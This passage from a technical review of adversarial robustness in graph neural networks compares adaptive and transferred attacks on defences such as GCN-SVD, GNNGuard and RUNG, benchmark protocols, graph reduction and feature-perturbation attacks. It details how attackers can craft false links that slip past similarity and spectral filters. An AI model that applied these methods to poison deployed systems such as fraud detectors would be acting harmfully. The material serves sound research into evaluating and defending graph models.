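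GCN-SVD took them three days. Ordinary attacks waste changes that its truncation to the $r$ largest singular values removes, and the gradient through the decomposition is very unstable. Their solution was to leave the decomposition of the known graph alone and estimate how much of each new link would survive. If $\delta A$ holds the attacker's changes and $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are the leading eigenvectors, the stand-in is

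$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx\mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12\,(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),\qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^{\top},$$

where LRA is the low-rank approximation. The number $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the kept components can represent a change at node $i$. The weights $W$ stay fixed during the search, so the gradient with respect to $\delta A$ is simple.

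In a small example graph, two hub papers are each linked to nine papers that have no other links. The adjacency matrix has four singular values of 3 and the rest are zero, so a defender who keeps four loses nothing. If the attacker links the two hubs, the new matrix still has only four nonzero singular values, and the false link keeps its full weight of 1. If the attacker instead links an outer paper of one group to an outer paper of the other, the truncation cuts the link's weight to 0.25. The stand-in gives weights of 1 and 0.11, which is accurate enough for the attacker to choose the better link.

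On a real graph, few papers are as useful to an attacker as the hubs. The values $P_{ii}$ always add up to $r$, the number of components the defender keeps. With $r = 50$ and 2,485 papers, the average is 0.02, and at most 250 papers can have a value of 0.2 or more. The greedy search skips pairs with a weight below 0.2, so it only considers links that touch at least one of these papers. The attacks on GCN-SVD did connect nodes that had very many links. Mujkanovic and colleagues suspect that the defence is unusually sensitive to changes at such nodes, but they do not fully explain why the damage was so large.

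Entezari and colleagues, who designed GCN-SVD, had tested it with their own adaptive attack, which altered Nettack's changes so that the truncation would keep them. This attack lowered accuracy, but far less than the later one did. A defence that withstands its designers' own attack may therefore still be weak.

The other five defences needed more tinkering than theory:

| Defence | What got in the attacker's way | What Mujkanovic and colleagues did |
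|---|---|---|
| Pro-GNN | The changes worked only if the victim trained with the same random seed | Attacked several models with different seeds, without the slow rank penalty |
| GNNGuard | Division by tiny numbers, and a filter that blocked gradients | Raised a small constant from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and moved the filter out of the gradient's way |
| RGCN | Unstable numbers when differentiating through training | Raised a similar constant from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
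| GRAND | Random deletions made every attack step noisy | Fixed the random seed and started from an attack on Pro-GNN |
| Soft median | Only existing neighbours had a gradient | Computed the distance to every node, not only to neighbours |

These obstacles are side effects of arithmetic and randomness and have little to do with robustness, but each could have made a weak defence look strong to someone who ran only a standard gradient attack.

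### Attacks that hide their traces

Many defences filter for a trace observed in one attack, often Nettack. An attacker who knows the filter can avoid it, and the successful attacks on the seven defences left different traces. Attacks on GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features, presumably to get past its similarity threshold. Attacks on single nodes protected by the soft median also favoured similar neighbours, though less strongly. Similarity mattered less when the attacker could change links all over the graph, perhaps because enough false neighbours change what counts as an outlier.

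Attacks on GCN-Jaccard had to use pairs of papers with some words in common, but they joined papers of different classes as often as attacks on a plain GCN did. Sharing enough words to pass the filter is evidently weak evidence that two papers belong to the same class. The attacks on GCN-SVD, GNNGuard and the soft median involved more pairs from the same class, so these defences blocked some of the cross-class links an attacker would otherwise have used.

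The spectral trace of attacks was just as unreliable. Attacks on GCN-SVD changed the large singular values more and the small ones less than attacks on a GCN did. Some effective attacks on the undefended GCN also changed mainly the large ones, although GCN-SVD is based on the observation that attacks mainly change the small ones. To notice such changes, defenders would need to know the clean graph's spectrum.

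An attacker can also build the disguise into the attack's objective. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* does this for attacks that add new nodes, by penalising changes that disturb the graph's homophily. *Devil's Hand* (2025) attacks graph learning on data that users have scrambled for privacy, a setting quite different from adding links to a citation network. It found no significant shift in the distribution of similarity between neighbours after its attack, and attributes this to the small scale of its changes, not to an explicit constraint. For poisoning by false links, the attacks on GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard are more direct evidence, because those defences forced the attacker to avoid dissimilar pairs.

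Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped Nettack's limit on changes to the degree distribution. They regard such a limit as similar to an additional weak defence, which an attacker can work around like any other.

### A reusable set of poisoned graphs

Designing an adaptive attack takes time, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from all their attacks as a first test for new defences. If a new defence loses its advantage over a GCN on any of these graphs, it is not robust in the worst case.

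The idea works because some attacks transfer well. Graphs made to defeat Pro-GNN did considerable damage to other models. Among pairs of transferred poisoning attacks, those made for Pro-GNN and RGCN were nearly always the strongest. But when Mujkanovic and colleagues tested every attack against every model on Cora-ML, the attack made for the model itself did the most damage in 15 of 16 cases.

Passing the test therefore proves little. If GCN-SVD were a new defence and the collection lacked the graphs made for it, GCN-SVD would partly pass, even though a tailored attack defeats it. The collection also contains only link changes to two small citation graphs. If a designer tunes a method until it passes on these particular graphs, they become another set of borrowed attacks.

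### Later adaptive tests

Hou and colleagues repeated these tests with more defences and with RUNG, their own aggregation rule. They ran PGD on each trained model with the weights held fixed, so the next table covers evasion. It gives accuracy on Cora-ML under global attack, where the MLP scored 65.0 percent. The last two columns come from linear interpolation of their accuracies between the measured budgets.

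| Model | Clean | 10% of links changed | 20% changed | Budget at which the MLP catches up | Area above the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 85.0 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 15% | 125 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 83.7 | 68.3 | 60.0 | 14% | 106 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 17% | 125 |
| GRAND | 86.1 | 70.7 | 61.6 | 16% | 141 |
| Pro-GNN | 85.6 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 18% | 147 |
| GARNET | 84.0 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 23% | 168 |
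| Soft median | 85.0 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 27% | 234 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 75.7 | 71.8 | about 40% | 295 |

GCN-Jaccard did worse than no defence, and GNNGuard only matched the GCN on area. The soft median again kept an advantage, with nearly twice the GCN's area, until the attacker could change more than a quarter of the links.

Attacks on single nodes did much more damage. When the attacker could change as many links as the target had, the GCN classified 2.7 percent of the targets correctly, Pro-GNN 4.0, GRAND 7.3, GNNGuard 14.0 and the soft median 46.7. RUNG reached 70.7 percent, and the MLP, which ignores links, 72.6. Even when the attacker could change only a fifth as many links as the target had, RUNG scored 75.3 percent, and its difference from the MLP was within the noise. The links gave no measurable benefit under any of these defences when an informed attacker targeted a single node.

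RUNG's results deserve some caution because Hou and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks on it. They also tried attacks transferred from the other models, and all of these were weaker than the direct attack. They did not test Elastic GNN with an adaptive attack because they considered it unclear how to attack its layers directly. They tested it only in the manner of the reusable test, and its good result there may partly reflect this difficulty.

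There is less evidence on larger graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted GCN-Jaccard to ogbn-arxiv, whose features are continuous, by filtering edges on cosine similarity. This version gave some protection against an attack made for a GCN, but it did slightly worse than the GCN against PR-BCD run on the filtered model itself. They tried only one random seed.

Adaptive attacks are harder to design for graph transformers, which let every node draw on every other node and take in the links through extra inputs such as shortest-path distances. These distances are whole numbers and have no gradient. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) designed the first adaptive attacks for five such models. For each component without a gradient, they built a continuous substitute that gives the same output as the original on any real graph. Graphormer, for example,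 learns a vector for each number of links a node can have. If the attack gives a node 3.4 links, the substitute mixes 60 percent of the vector for 3 with 40 percent of the vector for 4.

These adaptive attacks were usually much stronger than ones transferred from a GCN. In a test on fake-news detection, where each graph is a tree of retweets, the attacker attached real users from other trees. Changing 2 percent of the links could halve a model's accuracy, and a plain GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. On a set of Reddit discussion threads, however, the transferred attack did more damage to one transformer, SAN, than the adaptive attack did, possibly because the substitute for SAN's spectral inputs made the gradients noisy. Because an adaptive attack can be badly made, a careful test also includes transferred attacks and reports whichever does the most harm.

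Foth and colleagues tested only evasion, because graph transformers are rarely used on a single, partly labelled graph. They also trained Graphormer on freshly attacked graphs, which made it far more robust than a GCN trained the same way.

Most of the newer methods that clean the graph have not been tested this way. There seems to be no published adaptive attack on STABLE or SG-GSR. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* tests SG-GSR only against attacks that do not target its filters. An attacker could begin as with GCN-Jaccard, but use only pairs of papers that have both similar words and overlapping neighbourhoods. Requiring both kinds of similarity must leave fewer pairs than requiring similar words alone, and it is not known whether enough harmful ones would remain. However, the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked all lost a large part of their reported gains,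 so SG-GSR would probably lose some of its gains too.

Even *Talos* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a method designed in response to the adaptive attacks, lacks a test with an attack made for it. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that filters like GCN-Jaccard fail because they check only direct neighbours, while an attacker can contaminate a node through its neighbours' neighbours. Talos counts the paths of every length between each pair of nodes, gives longer paths less weight, and multiplies the result by the pair's word overlap. It then deletes the links that contribute least to the total. With 25 percent of Cora's links changed by Metattack, Talos scored 65.3 percent, GCN-Jaccard 61.0 and the GCN 52.4.

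That comparison used Metattack with a GCN as surrogate and PGD, with PR-BCD on PubMed. The paper describes no attack built against Talos itself. Its diagnosis is also incomplete, because the adaptive attack on GCN-Jaccard succeeded by choosing links that pass the filter, including links that touch the target directly. An attacker who knows Talos could compute the same path score for every candidate link and use those that rank high.

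### What a real attacker knows

Real attackers seldom know as much as the attackers in all these tests. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue in reply that a model that withstands a fully informed attacker is less likely to have weaknesses left for anyone else to find, so its owner can hope to avoid an arms race with attackers. They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a defence.

The objection that a real attacker would know too little is stronger for some defences than for others. To get past GCN-Jaccard, an attacker only needs to know that it removes links between dissimilar nodes. A fraudster could learn this by noticing that fake connections to similar customers work better. But the attack on GCN-SVD uses the leading eigenvectors of the entire graph, which someone outside a bank could not compute for its transaction network.

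Some attacks also don't need full knowledge of the model. The greedy search on single nodes uses only the model's class scores, not its parameters. But the number of model runs it needs grows with the budget, the number of nodes and the number of links the target has. Attacking a paper with five links in a graph of 2,485 nodes, with a budget of five, takes about 60,000 runs. A bank would probably notice that many queries to its model.

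Results with borrowed attacks therefore have some value to a defender who faces uninformed attackers, but attackers can read a published defence, and a better attack can appear at any time. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites this continual risk as the reason to seek mathematical guarantees, which hold against every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented.

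## Standardised re-tests on more varied graphs

Most published comparisons of defences come from researchers testing their own method, each with their own data split, target nodes and tuning. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues instead tested existing attacks and defences under a single protocol. They trained models 453,461 times, 354,501 of them to choose the models' settings.

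All seven of their attacks aim to make a model misclassify one chosen node. Three of them are Nettack, PGD and PR-BCD. FGA flips the link with the largest gradient on a surrogate GCN, SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target, and GOttack considers only nodes with certain positions in the local pattern of links. The seventh is a nearly random baseline. The test goes like this:

1. Split the nodes at random, with 10 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 80 percent for testing. Choose each model's settings by its accuracy on the validation nodes of the clean graph.
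2. Train the model and pick 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly.
3. For each of these nodes, change between one and five links, using an attack computed on a surrogate model.
4. Check the trained model's prediction on the altered graph (evasion), then retrain the model on that graph and check again (poisoning).

Ngo and colleagues ran this three times on each of five splits, so a typical score is based on 750 attacked nodes. The score is the misclassification rate, the share of those nodes that the model got wrong after the attack.

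### Eight defences under one protocol

With one changed link, poisoning flipped about 30 percent of the undefended GCN's predictions, averaged over the seven attacks on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. GNNGuard, which ignores links between nodes with dissimilar features, lowered the average to 5.92 percent. The next table averages the evasion and poisoning results. RUNG and GCORN have no results for PubMed because they exceeded the time limit. GCORN keeps the model's weight matrices close to orthonormal so small changes in the input can't grow from layer to layer.

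| Defence | Misclassified, one link changed (%) | Misclassified, five links changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 5.5 | 17.6 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 33.2 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| GRAND | 20.3 | 40.9 |
| GCORN | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| Elastic GNN | 23.4 | 43.9 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| RGCN | 28.8 | 55.6 |

The undefended GCN's average with one change, computed in the same way, is about 29 percent, so RGCN gave no protection. GCN-Jaccard was only about four points better than no defence, although it deletes links on much the same grounds as GNNGuard. The protocol may explain the gap between GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard. Choosing settings by accuracy on the clean graph favours a filter that deletes few links, because deleting genuine ones lowers accuracy. GNNGuard's similarity threshold seems to have stayed fixed, so this selection would not have affected its filter. Ngo and colleagues tried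 48 combinations of settings for GNNGuard, and the listed choices of layers, hidden units, learning rate, dropout and weight decay already multiply to 48.

### An attack that needs no model

The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no surrogate, gradients or labels. For each change, it tosses a coin to decide whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it draws a random set of nodes not linked to the target and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, it draws some of the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest total of feature values.

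Against three defended models on the three citation graphs, this attack had the highest misclassification rate in 18 of 45 poisoning settings and 19 of 45 evasion settings. Against GRAND, it was the strongest attack in 26 of 30 settings. With two poisoning changes per target on Cora, GRAND misclassified 64 percent of the targets and GARNET 38 percent, both worse than the undefended GCN's 23 percent.

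The GCN probably copes so well because its degree normalisation gives a hub very little weight in the target's average. For the same reason, linking to hubs does little to help an attack computed on a surrogate GCN, so tests with such attacks can miss a model's weakness to hubs. Ngo and colleagues similarly suspect that defences generalise badly to simple attacks that don't follow the usual optimisation. When they split the baseline into two versions, the one that only adds links to well-connected nodes often did more damage than the full attack.

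On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, the baseline was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models, and Nettack was the strongest overall. PR-BCD beat Nettack in 10 of 15 evasion settings when the victim was a GCN, the same kind of model as its surrogate, but it did not keep this advantage against other architectures.

### Which nodes the attacker has to move

Most earlier tests of attacks on single nodes use the same method of choosing targets as the original Nettack experiments, which took the 10 correctly classified nodes with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest and 20 random ones. Few nodes in a citation graph have many links, so such a sample contains few well-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues took 10 nodes from each of five groups: highest degree, lowest degree, largest margin, smallest margin and random.

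Every attack did badly on the best-connected nodes, and even undefended models misclassified only 5 to 28 percent of them. The next table gives average misclassification rates by number of links for four undefended models under evasion attacks by Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD.

| Links of the target | Misclassified on Cora (%) | Misclassified on Citeseer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
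| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 8 | 50 | 26 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

The decline reverses on Cora, where the rate rises from 29 percent at nine links to 47 percent at twelve, probably because few nodes have that many links. Across all the undefended models, including degree in the selection lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 points on average. For PR-BCD with two changes against a GCN on PubMed, the drop was 26 points. An attack paper and a re-test can therefore report very different success rates for the same attack on the same graph.

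Part of this effect comes from the attacker's budget. Ngo and colleagues allowed between one and five changes for every target, whereas the original Nettack tests allowed two more changes than the target had links. Mujkanovic and colleagues' tests showed that well-connected nodes are safer only if the budget doesn't grow with their number of links. A budget that doesn't grow may be more realistic for an attacker who has to pay for each fake link, and it suggests that a defender should concentrate on nodes with few links, as Ngo and colleagues recommend.

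### Tuned and untuned victims

Many attack papers test against a GCN with fixed settings that were not tuned for the graph. Ngo and colleagues compared models with fixed settings to ones they had tuned on validation nodes. The misclassification rate differed by about five percentage points on average, and in one case by almost 21. On Cora and Citeseer, tuning made GIN, which by default sums each node's neighbours' vectors, about 15 points more vulnerable to poisoning by SGA. On PubMed, tuning made GraphSAGE, another undefended model, up to 19 points less vulnerable to Nettack.

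Some of the settings directly affect robustness, such as the number of layers and whether the model combines neighbours by sum, mean or maximum. Suppose a node has three real neighbours with the value 1 and a false one with the value −9. The mean is −1.5 and the maximum is still 1. If the false neighbour has the value 11 instead, the mean is 3.5 and the maximum is 11. A choice that barely affects accuracy on the clean graph can therefore determine which attacks work.

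Tuning also changes how attacks rank. Tuning GIN and GraphSAGE reduced the near-random baseline's success by about nine points on average, so with untuned models the baseline would have looked much closer to the optimised attacks.

Selection used a clean graph, which a defender against poisoning doesn't have, but this matters little in this test. At most five links near one node differ between the clean and poisoned graphs, so the validation accuracies would be almost the same on either.

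### Why the verdicts on GNNGuard differ

GNNGuard is the best defence on citation graphs in this benchmark, yet it failed in the adaptive tests. The main difference between the two evaluations is what the attacker knows. Ngo and colleagues wanted to model a setting in which neither side knows the other's method, and they explicitly exclude attacks built around each defence's mechanism. Their attackers choose links using a surrogate GCN and so mostly join dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard filters out such links. The low rate therefore measures how well GNNGuard blocks links chosen without regard to it.

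The benchmark includes one adaptive attack, a version of PR-BCD that Ngo and colleagues ran directly on two defended models, Elastic GNN and RGCN, but not on GNNGuard. Its results differed little from those of the version computed on a GCN and transferred. On RGCN the adaptive version was sometimes weaker. With two links changed on Cora under evasion, it flipped 49 percent of the targets, compared with 58 percent for the transferred version. An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without, so the adaptive attack had probably not overcome RGCN's numerical instability, which Mujkanovic and colleagues had to work around.

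The misclassification rate also doesn't show how much a defence lowers accuracy on a clean graph, because it counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. Wu, Chow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction*, measured ordinary test accuracy. On clean Cora, GNNGuard scored 80.6 percent and the GCN 84.1. When Metattack changed 5 percent of the links, GNNGuard scored 76.3 percent, the GCN 74.5 and an undefended graph attention network 77.8. On PubMed, GNNGuard scored highest under the same attack, with 84.7 percent compared with 78.1 for the GCN and 83.0 for the graph attention network.

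### Graphs where neighbours differ in class

Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of Wikipedia pages in which most links join pages of different classes. In Ngo and colleagues' tests on undefended models, changing one link flipped 34 percent of predictions on these networks, compared with 28 percent on the citation graphs. Changing five links flipped 47 percent, compared with 52 percent on the citation graphs.

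The ranking of attacks nearly reversed on these graphs, with FGA the best and Nettack the second-worst. With one poisoning change on Squirrel, the GCN misclassified 3 percent of targets under Nettack and 64 percent under FGA. The near-random baseline came second on average, but its results varied widely from run to run. An evaluation that uses only Nettack would make an undefended GCN look almost invulnerable on Squirrel.

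GNNGuard deleted every link in Chameleon, and its misclassification rate was zero under every attack and budget. Without links, GNNGuard is just an MLP, so this result isn't robustness in any useful sense. Ma and colleagues showed that links are useful on Chameleon, so discarding them could greatly reduce accuracy. On Squirrel, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was about 36 percent under most poisoning attacks, whether the attacker changed one link or five. Zhang and Zitnik had proposed comparing nodes' structural roles on such graphs, but the benchmark tested the version that compares features.

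RUNG ignores links between nodes whose vectors differ too much. Under evasion, it had the lowest misclassification rates on these graphs apart from GNNGuard's zero. With one link changed, it misclassified 1.7 percent of the targets on Squirrel and 1.3 percent on Chameleon. When Ngo and colleagues retrained it on the altered graph, as in a poisoning attack, the rates rose to 13.6 and 12.3 percent, above GRAND's 9.5 and 4.8 percent. Some of RUNG's increase may come from retraining itself, which can flip predictions near the decision boundary even if the links stay the same.

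The benchmark interprets such low rates inconsistently. The main text calls RUNG the best defence on heterophilous graphs, but an appendix treats the same fall in RUNG's rate as a sign that it becomes unstable there. A low rate is good for the defender because it means that the attacks flipped few correct predictions. But a model can have a low rate either because it resists false links or because it makes little use of any links, and only comparing its accuracy with an MLP's can show which.

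### Large graphs

Ngo and colleagues limited each experiment on ogbn-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers, to 120 hours. Only three of the seven attacks and two undefended models finished, and no defence did. FGA and PGD ran out of memory because they need the full adjacency matrix. Nettack and GOttack fit into memory but are slow. Nettack needs about 21 minutes per target for a single change, so one round of 50 targets takes about 17 hours, and the protocol needs three rounds at each of five budgets.

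SGA needs about half a second per target because it searches only the target's surroundings, and it was also the strongest of the three attacks. Against a GCN under poisoning, it flipped 37 percent of the targets with one change and 59 percent with five. PR-BCD flipped 39 percent with five changes, about the same as the near-random baseline. Geisler and colleagues had reported that PR-BCD flipped 99 percent of targets on this graph with half as many changes as the target had links. The gap may be partly because Ngo and colleagues' sample includes the 10 best-connected papers, for which five changes are very few. SGA's success against the GCN also levelled off just below 60 percent, as would happen if it failed on the 10 best-connected and the 10 most confidently classified targets in each sample of 50.

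Defences can also be too slow, even on a graph of moderate size. RUNG took 71 minutes on average to train on PubMed, compared with four seconds for GNNGuard. At that rate, trying RUNG's 216 combinations of settings on one split would take more than ten days. After tuning, a poisoning test needs a new training run for every target and every budget.

### Graphs reduced for speed

People who train on large graphs often shrink them first, and Wu, Chow and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned graphs. Sparsification keeps all the nodes and deletes some of the links. Coarsening merges groups of nodes into supernodes, each with the average features of its members and their most common label. They applied seven global attacks that could change 5 percent of the links, then reduced the poisoned graph with one of four sparsification or six coarsening methods. Sparsification left about a third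 of the links, and coarsening about a third of the nodes. They trained on the reduced graph and tested on the full poisoned graph. The next table shows a GCN's accuracy in percent with three of these methods. On the clean graphs, the undefended GCN's accuracy was 84.1 percent on Cora, 86.2 on PubMed and 92.4 on CS, a network of computer science authors.

| Graph and attack | No reduction | Sparsified (Local Degree) | Sparsified (SCAN) | Coarsened (heavy-edge matching) |
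|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Metattack | 74.5 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| PubMed, Metattack | 78.1 | 86.3 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| CS, Metattack | 82.3 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 84.5 |
| PubMed, PGD | 81.3 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 79.2 |

Sparsification undid most of Metattack's damage in all but a few cases, although nobody had designed it as a defence. Local Degree, which picks the links to keep by the degrees of their nodes, fully restored the accuracy on PubMed, perhaps because Metattack's false links often join two nodes with few neighbours. SCAN, which compares the neighbourhoods of linked nodes, lowered it further.

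Sparsification did not help against PGD, although it deleted roughly 60 percent or more of the false links under either attack. Wu, Chow and colleagues found the reason by training a GCN on the clean PubMed graph and testing it on the poisoned one. Its accuracy was 86.7 percent on Metattack's graph, compared with 78.1 percent for a GCN trained on the poisoned graph. On PGD's graph, accuracy was 81.4 percent either way. Metattack distorts the weights during training, so a cleaner training graph is enough. PGD's links distort the neighbourhood averages when the model makes its predictions, and the sparsification test had put the false links back by then. A defender could also make predictions on the sparsified graph, but the published results don't cover that.

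Wu, Chow and colleagues conclude that coarsening amplifies attacks. For Metattack, this is true only on PubMed. On Cora and CS, the GCN was more accurate with all six coarsening methods than on the full poisoned graph. Against PGD, coarsening usually lowered accuracy by a point or two, and some of that may be the normal effect of training on fewer nodes.

If a false link leads coarsening to merge three papers on one topic with four on another, all seven become one supernode, a single training example with the second topic's label. On PubMed, 53 percent of nodes had a different label from their supernode after Metattack, up from 43 percent on the clean graph. Merging can also weaken GNNGuard, which can only ignore links that are still in the graph. Its accuracy on PubMed under Metattack was 84.7 percent without reduction, about the same after sparsification and 48.0 percent after coarsening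 with heavy-edge matching. Coarsening had merged more than 80 percent of the false links into supernodes. On CS, where it had merged fewer than 30 percent, GNNGuard lost little accuracy.

### Whether learned structure helps on clean graphs

Methods that clean a poisoned graph belong to a larger family called graph structure learning, which rebuilds or reweights a graph to improve accuracy. If structure learning also improves accuracy on unpoisoned graphs, that gain might explain some of a defence's apparent robustness. In *Rethinking Structure Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned all models equally and found no consistent gain.

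Zheng and colleagues first added learned links to four standard models on 14 graphs, testing nine ways to build the new graph and combine it with the old one. The plain GCN had an average rank of 1.4 among the eleven models in its comparison, while the best version with learned links averaged 4.3. On PubMed, the plain GCN scored 89.5 percent and the best version with learned links scored 88.9. The team then took eight published structure-learning methods and replaced the learned graph with either the original graph or an MLP layer. The results were mostly similar or better, and training was usually several times faster.

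GRCN, which reweights links by comparing a classifier's own vectors, was one exception. It scored 83.8 percent on Cora with its learned graph and 81.7 with the original one, and the gap on Citeseer was about three points. So learned structure can help some methods on some graphs, but not reliably.

Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the reported gains to the vectors from which these methods build the new graph, which often come from a pretrained model. Their theoretical argument is that a graph built only from a set of vectors $B$ adds nothing that isn't already in $B$. If $B'$ is the result of averaging $B$ over the new neighbours and $Y$ the labels, then

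$$I(Y;B')\le I(Y;B),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. By this argument, an MLP that receives $B$ can in principle do at least as well as a graph model that averages $B$ over the learned links. The bound describes what an ideal classifier could extract. With few labels, averaging might still make the same information easier to learn. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover methods that optimise the graph during training, as Pro-GNN does.

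These experiments used clean graphs, where the original links are a strong alternative to learned ones. They don't show that cleaning a poisoned graph is pointless, because the attacker has tampered with the links there. The argument does apply to links that a defence adds because two nodes have similar vectors, as STABLE does. STABLE also gives its classifier learned vectors instead of raw words, and those vectors may account for some of its gain. Feeding the same vectors to an MLP on a poisoned graph would separate the two effects.

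Later evidence suggests that some benchmarks barely test the use of graph structure. *Position* (2025), a critique of benchmarks in graph learning, covers a different task, predicting a property of a whole graph such as a molecule. Replacing each real graph with a fixed pattern of links that carried no information about the task gave equal or better results in 5 of 9 experiments. On one set of molecules, one of the models did best with no links at all. Researchers can't use data like these to tell whether a defence works, because a model could lose the links without doing worse.

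### Simulated fraud and evidence from deployed systems

Of these tests, the simulated review fraud in *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* comes closest to realistic tampering. Two products are linked when they share a reviewer, so a fraudster who reviews 10 products creates up to 45 links among them, and 100 such fraudsters create up to 4,500. The usual threat model instead gives an attacker a budget of single links, each of which can be placed anywhere. The simulated fraudsters picked products at random, whereas a real seller would pick them for profit and an informed attacker would pick them to damage the model. Even this random fraud lowered SG-GSR's accuracy about as much as it lowered the undefended network's.

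There seems to be no published account of anyone poisoning a graph neural network in commercial or public use. People do tamper with real networks. Web spammers build link farms to raise their pages in search rankings, and sellers pay for fake reviews. These practices show that people will pay for false links when it is profitable, but they target rankings and reputations, and no published study seems to have traced a deployed graph model's errors to them. A bank that discovered a poisoning attack would have little reason to publicise it, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen.

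## Attacks on node features and text, and defences that use language models

Most of the attacks described so far change links and leave the nodes' own data alone. GNNGuard, RUNG and the MLP baseline all rely on that data being unaltered, which is no longer guaranteed when an attacker can also rewrite an abstract, a profile or a product review.

### How a changed feature spreads

Suppose an attacker adds a matrix of changes $\Delta X$ to the features of a trained GCN with $L$ layers. Without the nonlinearity, the class scores change by

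$$R=\hat A^{L}\,\Delta X\,W,$$

where $\hat A$ is the degree-normalised adjacency matrix and $W$ is the product of the weight matrices. The entries of $\hat A^{L}$ determine how much of a change at one node reaches another. In a long ring of papers, each linked to two others, a two-layer GCN passes on 1/3 of a change in the paper's own words, 2/9 of a change in a neighbour's and 1/9 of a change two steps away. Papers further off have no effect.

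A false link does more damage than a changed word because it brings in all of another paper's words at once. In the toy graph used earlier to explain Nettack, paper $t$ has a margin of 1.00. Adding one theory word to $t$ lowers the margin to 0.67, and the attacker needs four such words to make it negative. A single link to the theory paper $p$ instead lowers the margin to −0.17.

In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) let attackers change five words per target on Cora. Nettack flipped 19.5 percent of the GCN's predictions, and their own attack, SepAttack, flipped 23.0 percent. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, changing a single link flipped about 30 percent, although that test used different targets and retrained the model. SepAttack still flipped 19.0 percent when it could change only the words of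 the target's neighbours, so leaving a node's own text unchanged gives it little protection.

### The best feature change for a linear model

Mafi and colleagues also asked which change does the most harm when the attacker can reach every node. They maximise the size of the shift in the scores,

$$\max_{\Delta X}\ \big\|\hat A^{L}\,\Delta X\,W\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Delta X\|_F^2\le\gamma ,$$

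where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest singular value, $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\gamma$ is the budget. The solution is

$$\Delta X^{*}=\sqrt{\gamma}\;v\,w_1^{\top},\qquad v_i=\frac{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \tilde d_j}} .$$

The vector $v$ sets how much to change each node and depends only on the degrees $\tilde d_i$. The vector $w_1$ sets which features to change and depends only on the weights. It is the top singular vector of $W$, the combination of features that $W$ amplifies most.

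The degree factor comes from the averaging. Most patterns of change shrink as they pass through a layer, because the changes at neighbouring nodes partly cancel, but the pattern $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$ doesn't. A node receives $\sqrt{\tilde d_j}/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}=1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$ from itself and from each neighbour, and these $\tilde d_i$ equal terms add up to $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$ again. The attacker therefore uses the whole budget on this pattern, whatever the number of layers. A paper with 99 links gets a change five times as large as a paper with three.

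The proof assumes that the GCN has no nonlinearity, that the graph is connected and undirected, and that the attacker knows the trained weights and can change any feature by any fraction. It measures the shift in the scores, not the number of errors. The attack shifts every node's scores in the same direction, so it pushes all nodes towards the same classes, and nodes that already belong to those classes are still classified correctly.

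Mafi and colleagues tested the formula on an ordinary GCN with a budget of $\gamma=100$, enough to change 100 words in the whole graph. They also replaced one factor or the other with a random vector. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Graph | Features | Clean | Only the degree factor | Only the weight factor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0 or 1 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| Citeseer | 0 or 1 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 62.1 |
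| Cora-ML | numeric | 85.5 | 85.4 | 74.3 | 28.1 |
| PubMed | numeric | 86.1 | 86.0 | 75.0 | 42.4 |

The attack needs both factors, and it does far more damage where features are numeric. The results for Cora and Citeseer are also somewhat artificial, because the attack changes each paper's features by about 0.2 in total, and a real attacker cannot add a fraction of a word. The damage also depends on the set-up. In another test with the same budget, on the standard split with 140 labelled papers, accuracy on Cora fell from 82.7 to 16.0 percent.

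The formula is optimal only for the linear model. With the same budget, PGD applied to the features lowered the real GCN's performance by 76 points on Cora-ML and 64 on PubMed, compared with 57 and 44 for SepAttack. The formula's practical advantage is that it needs no gradients.

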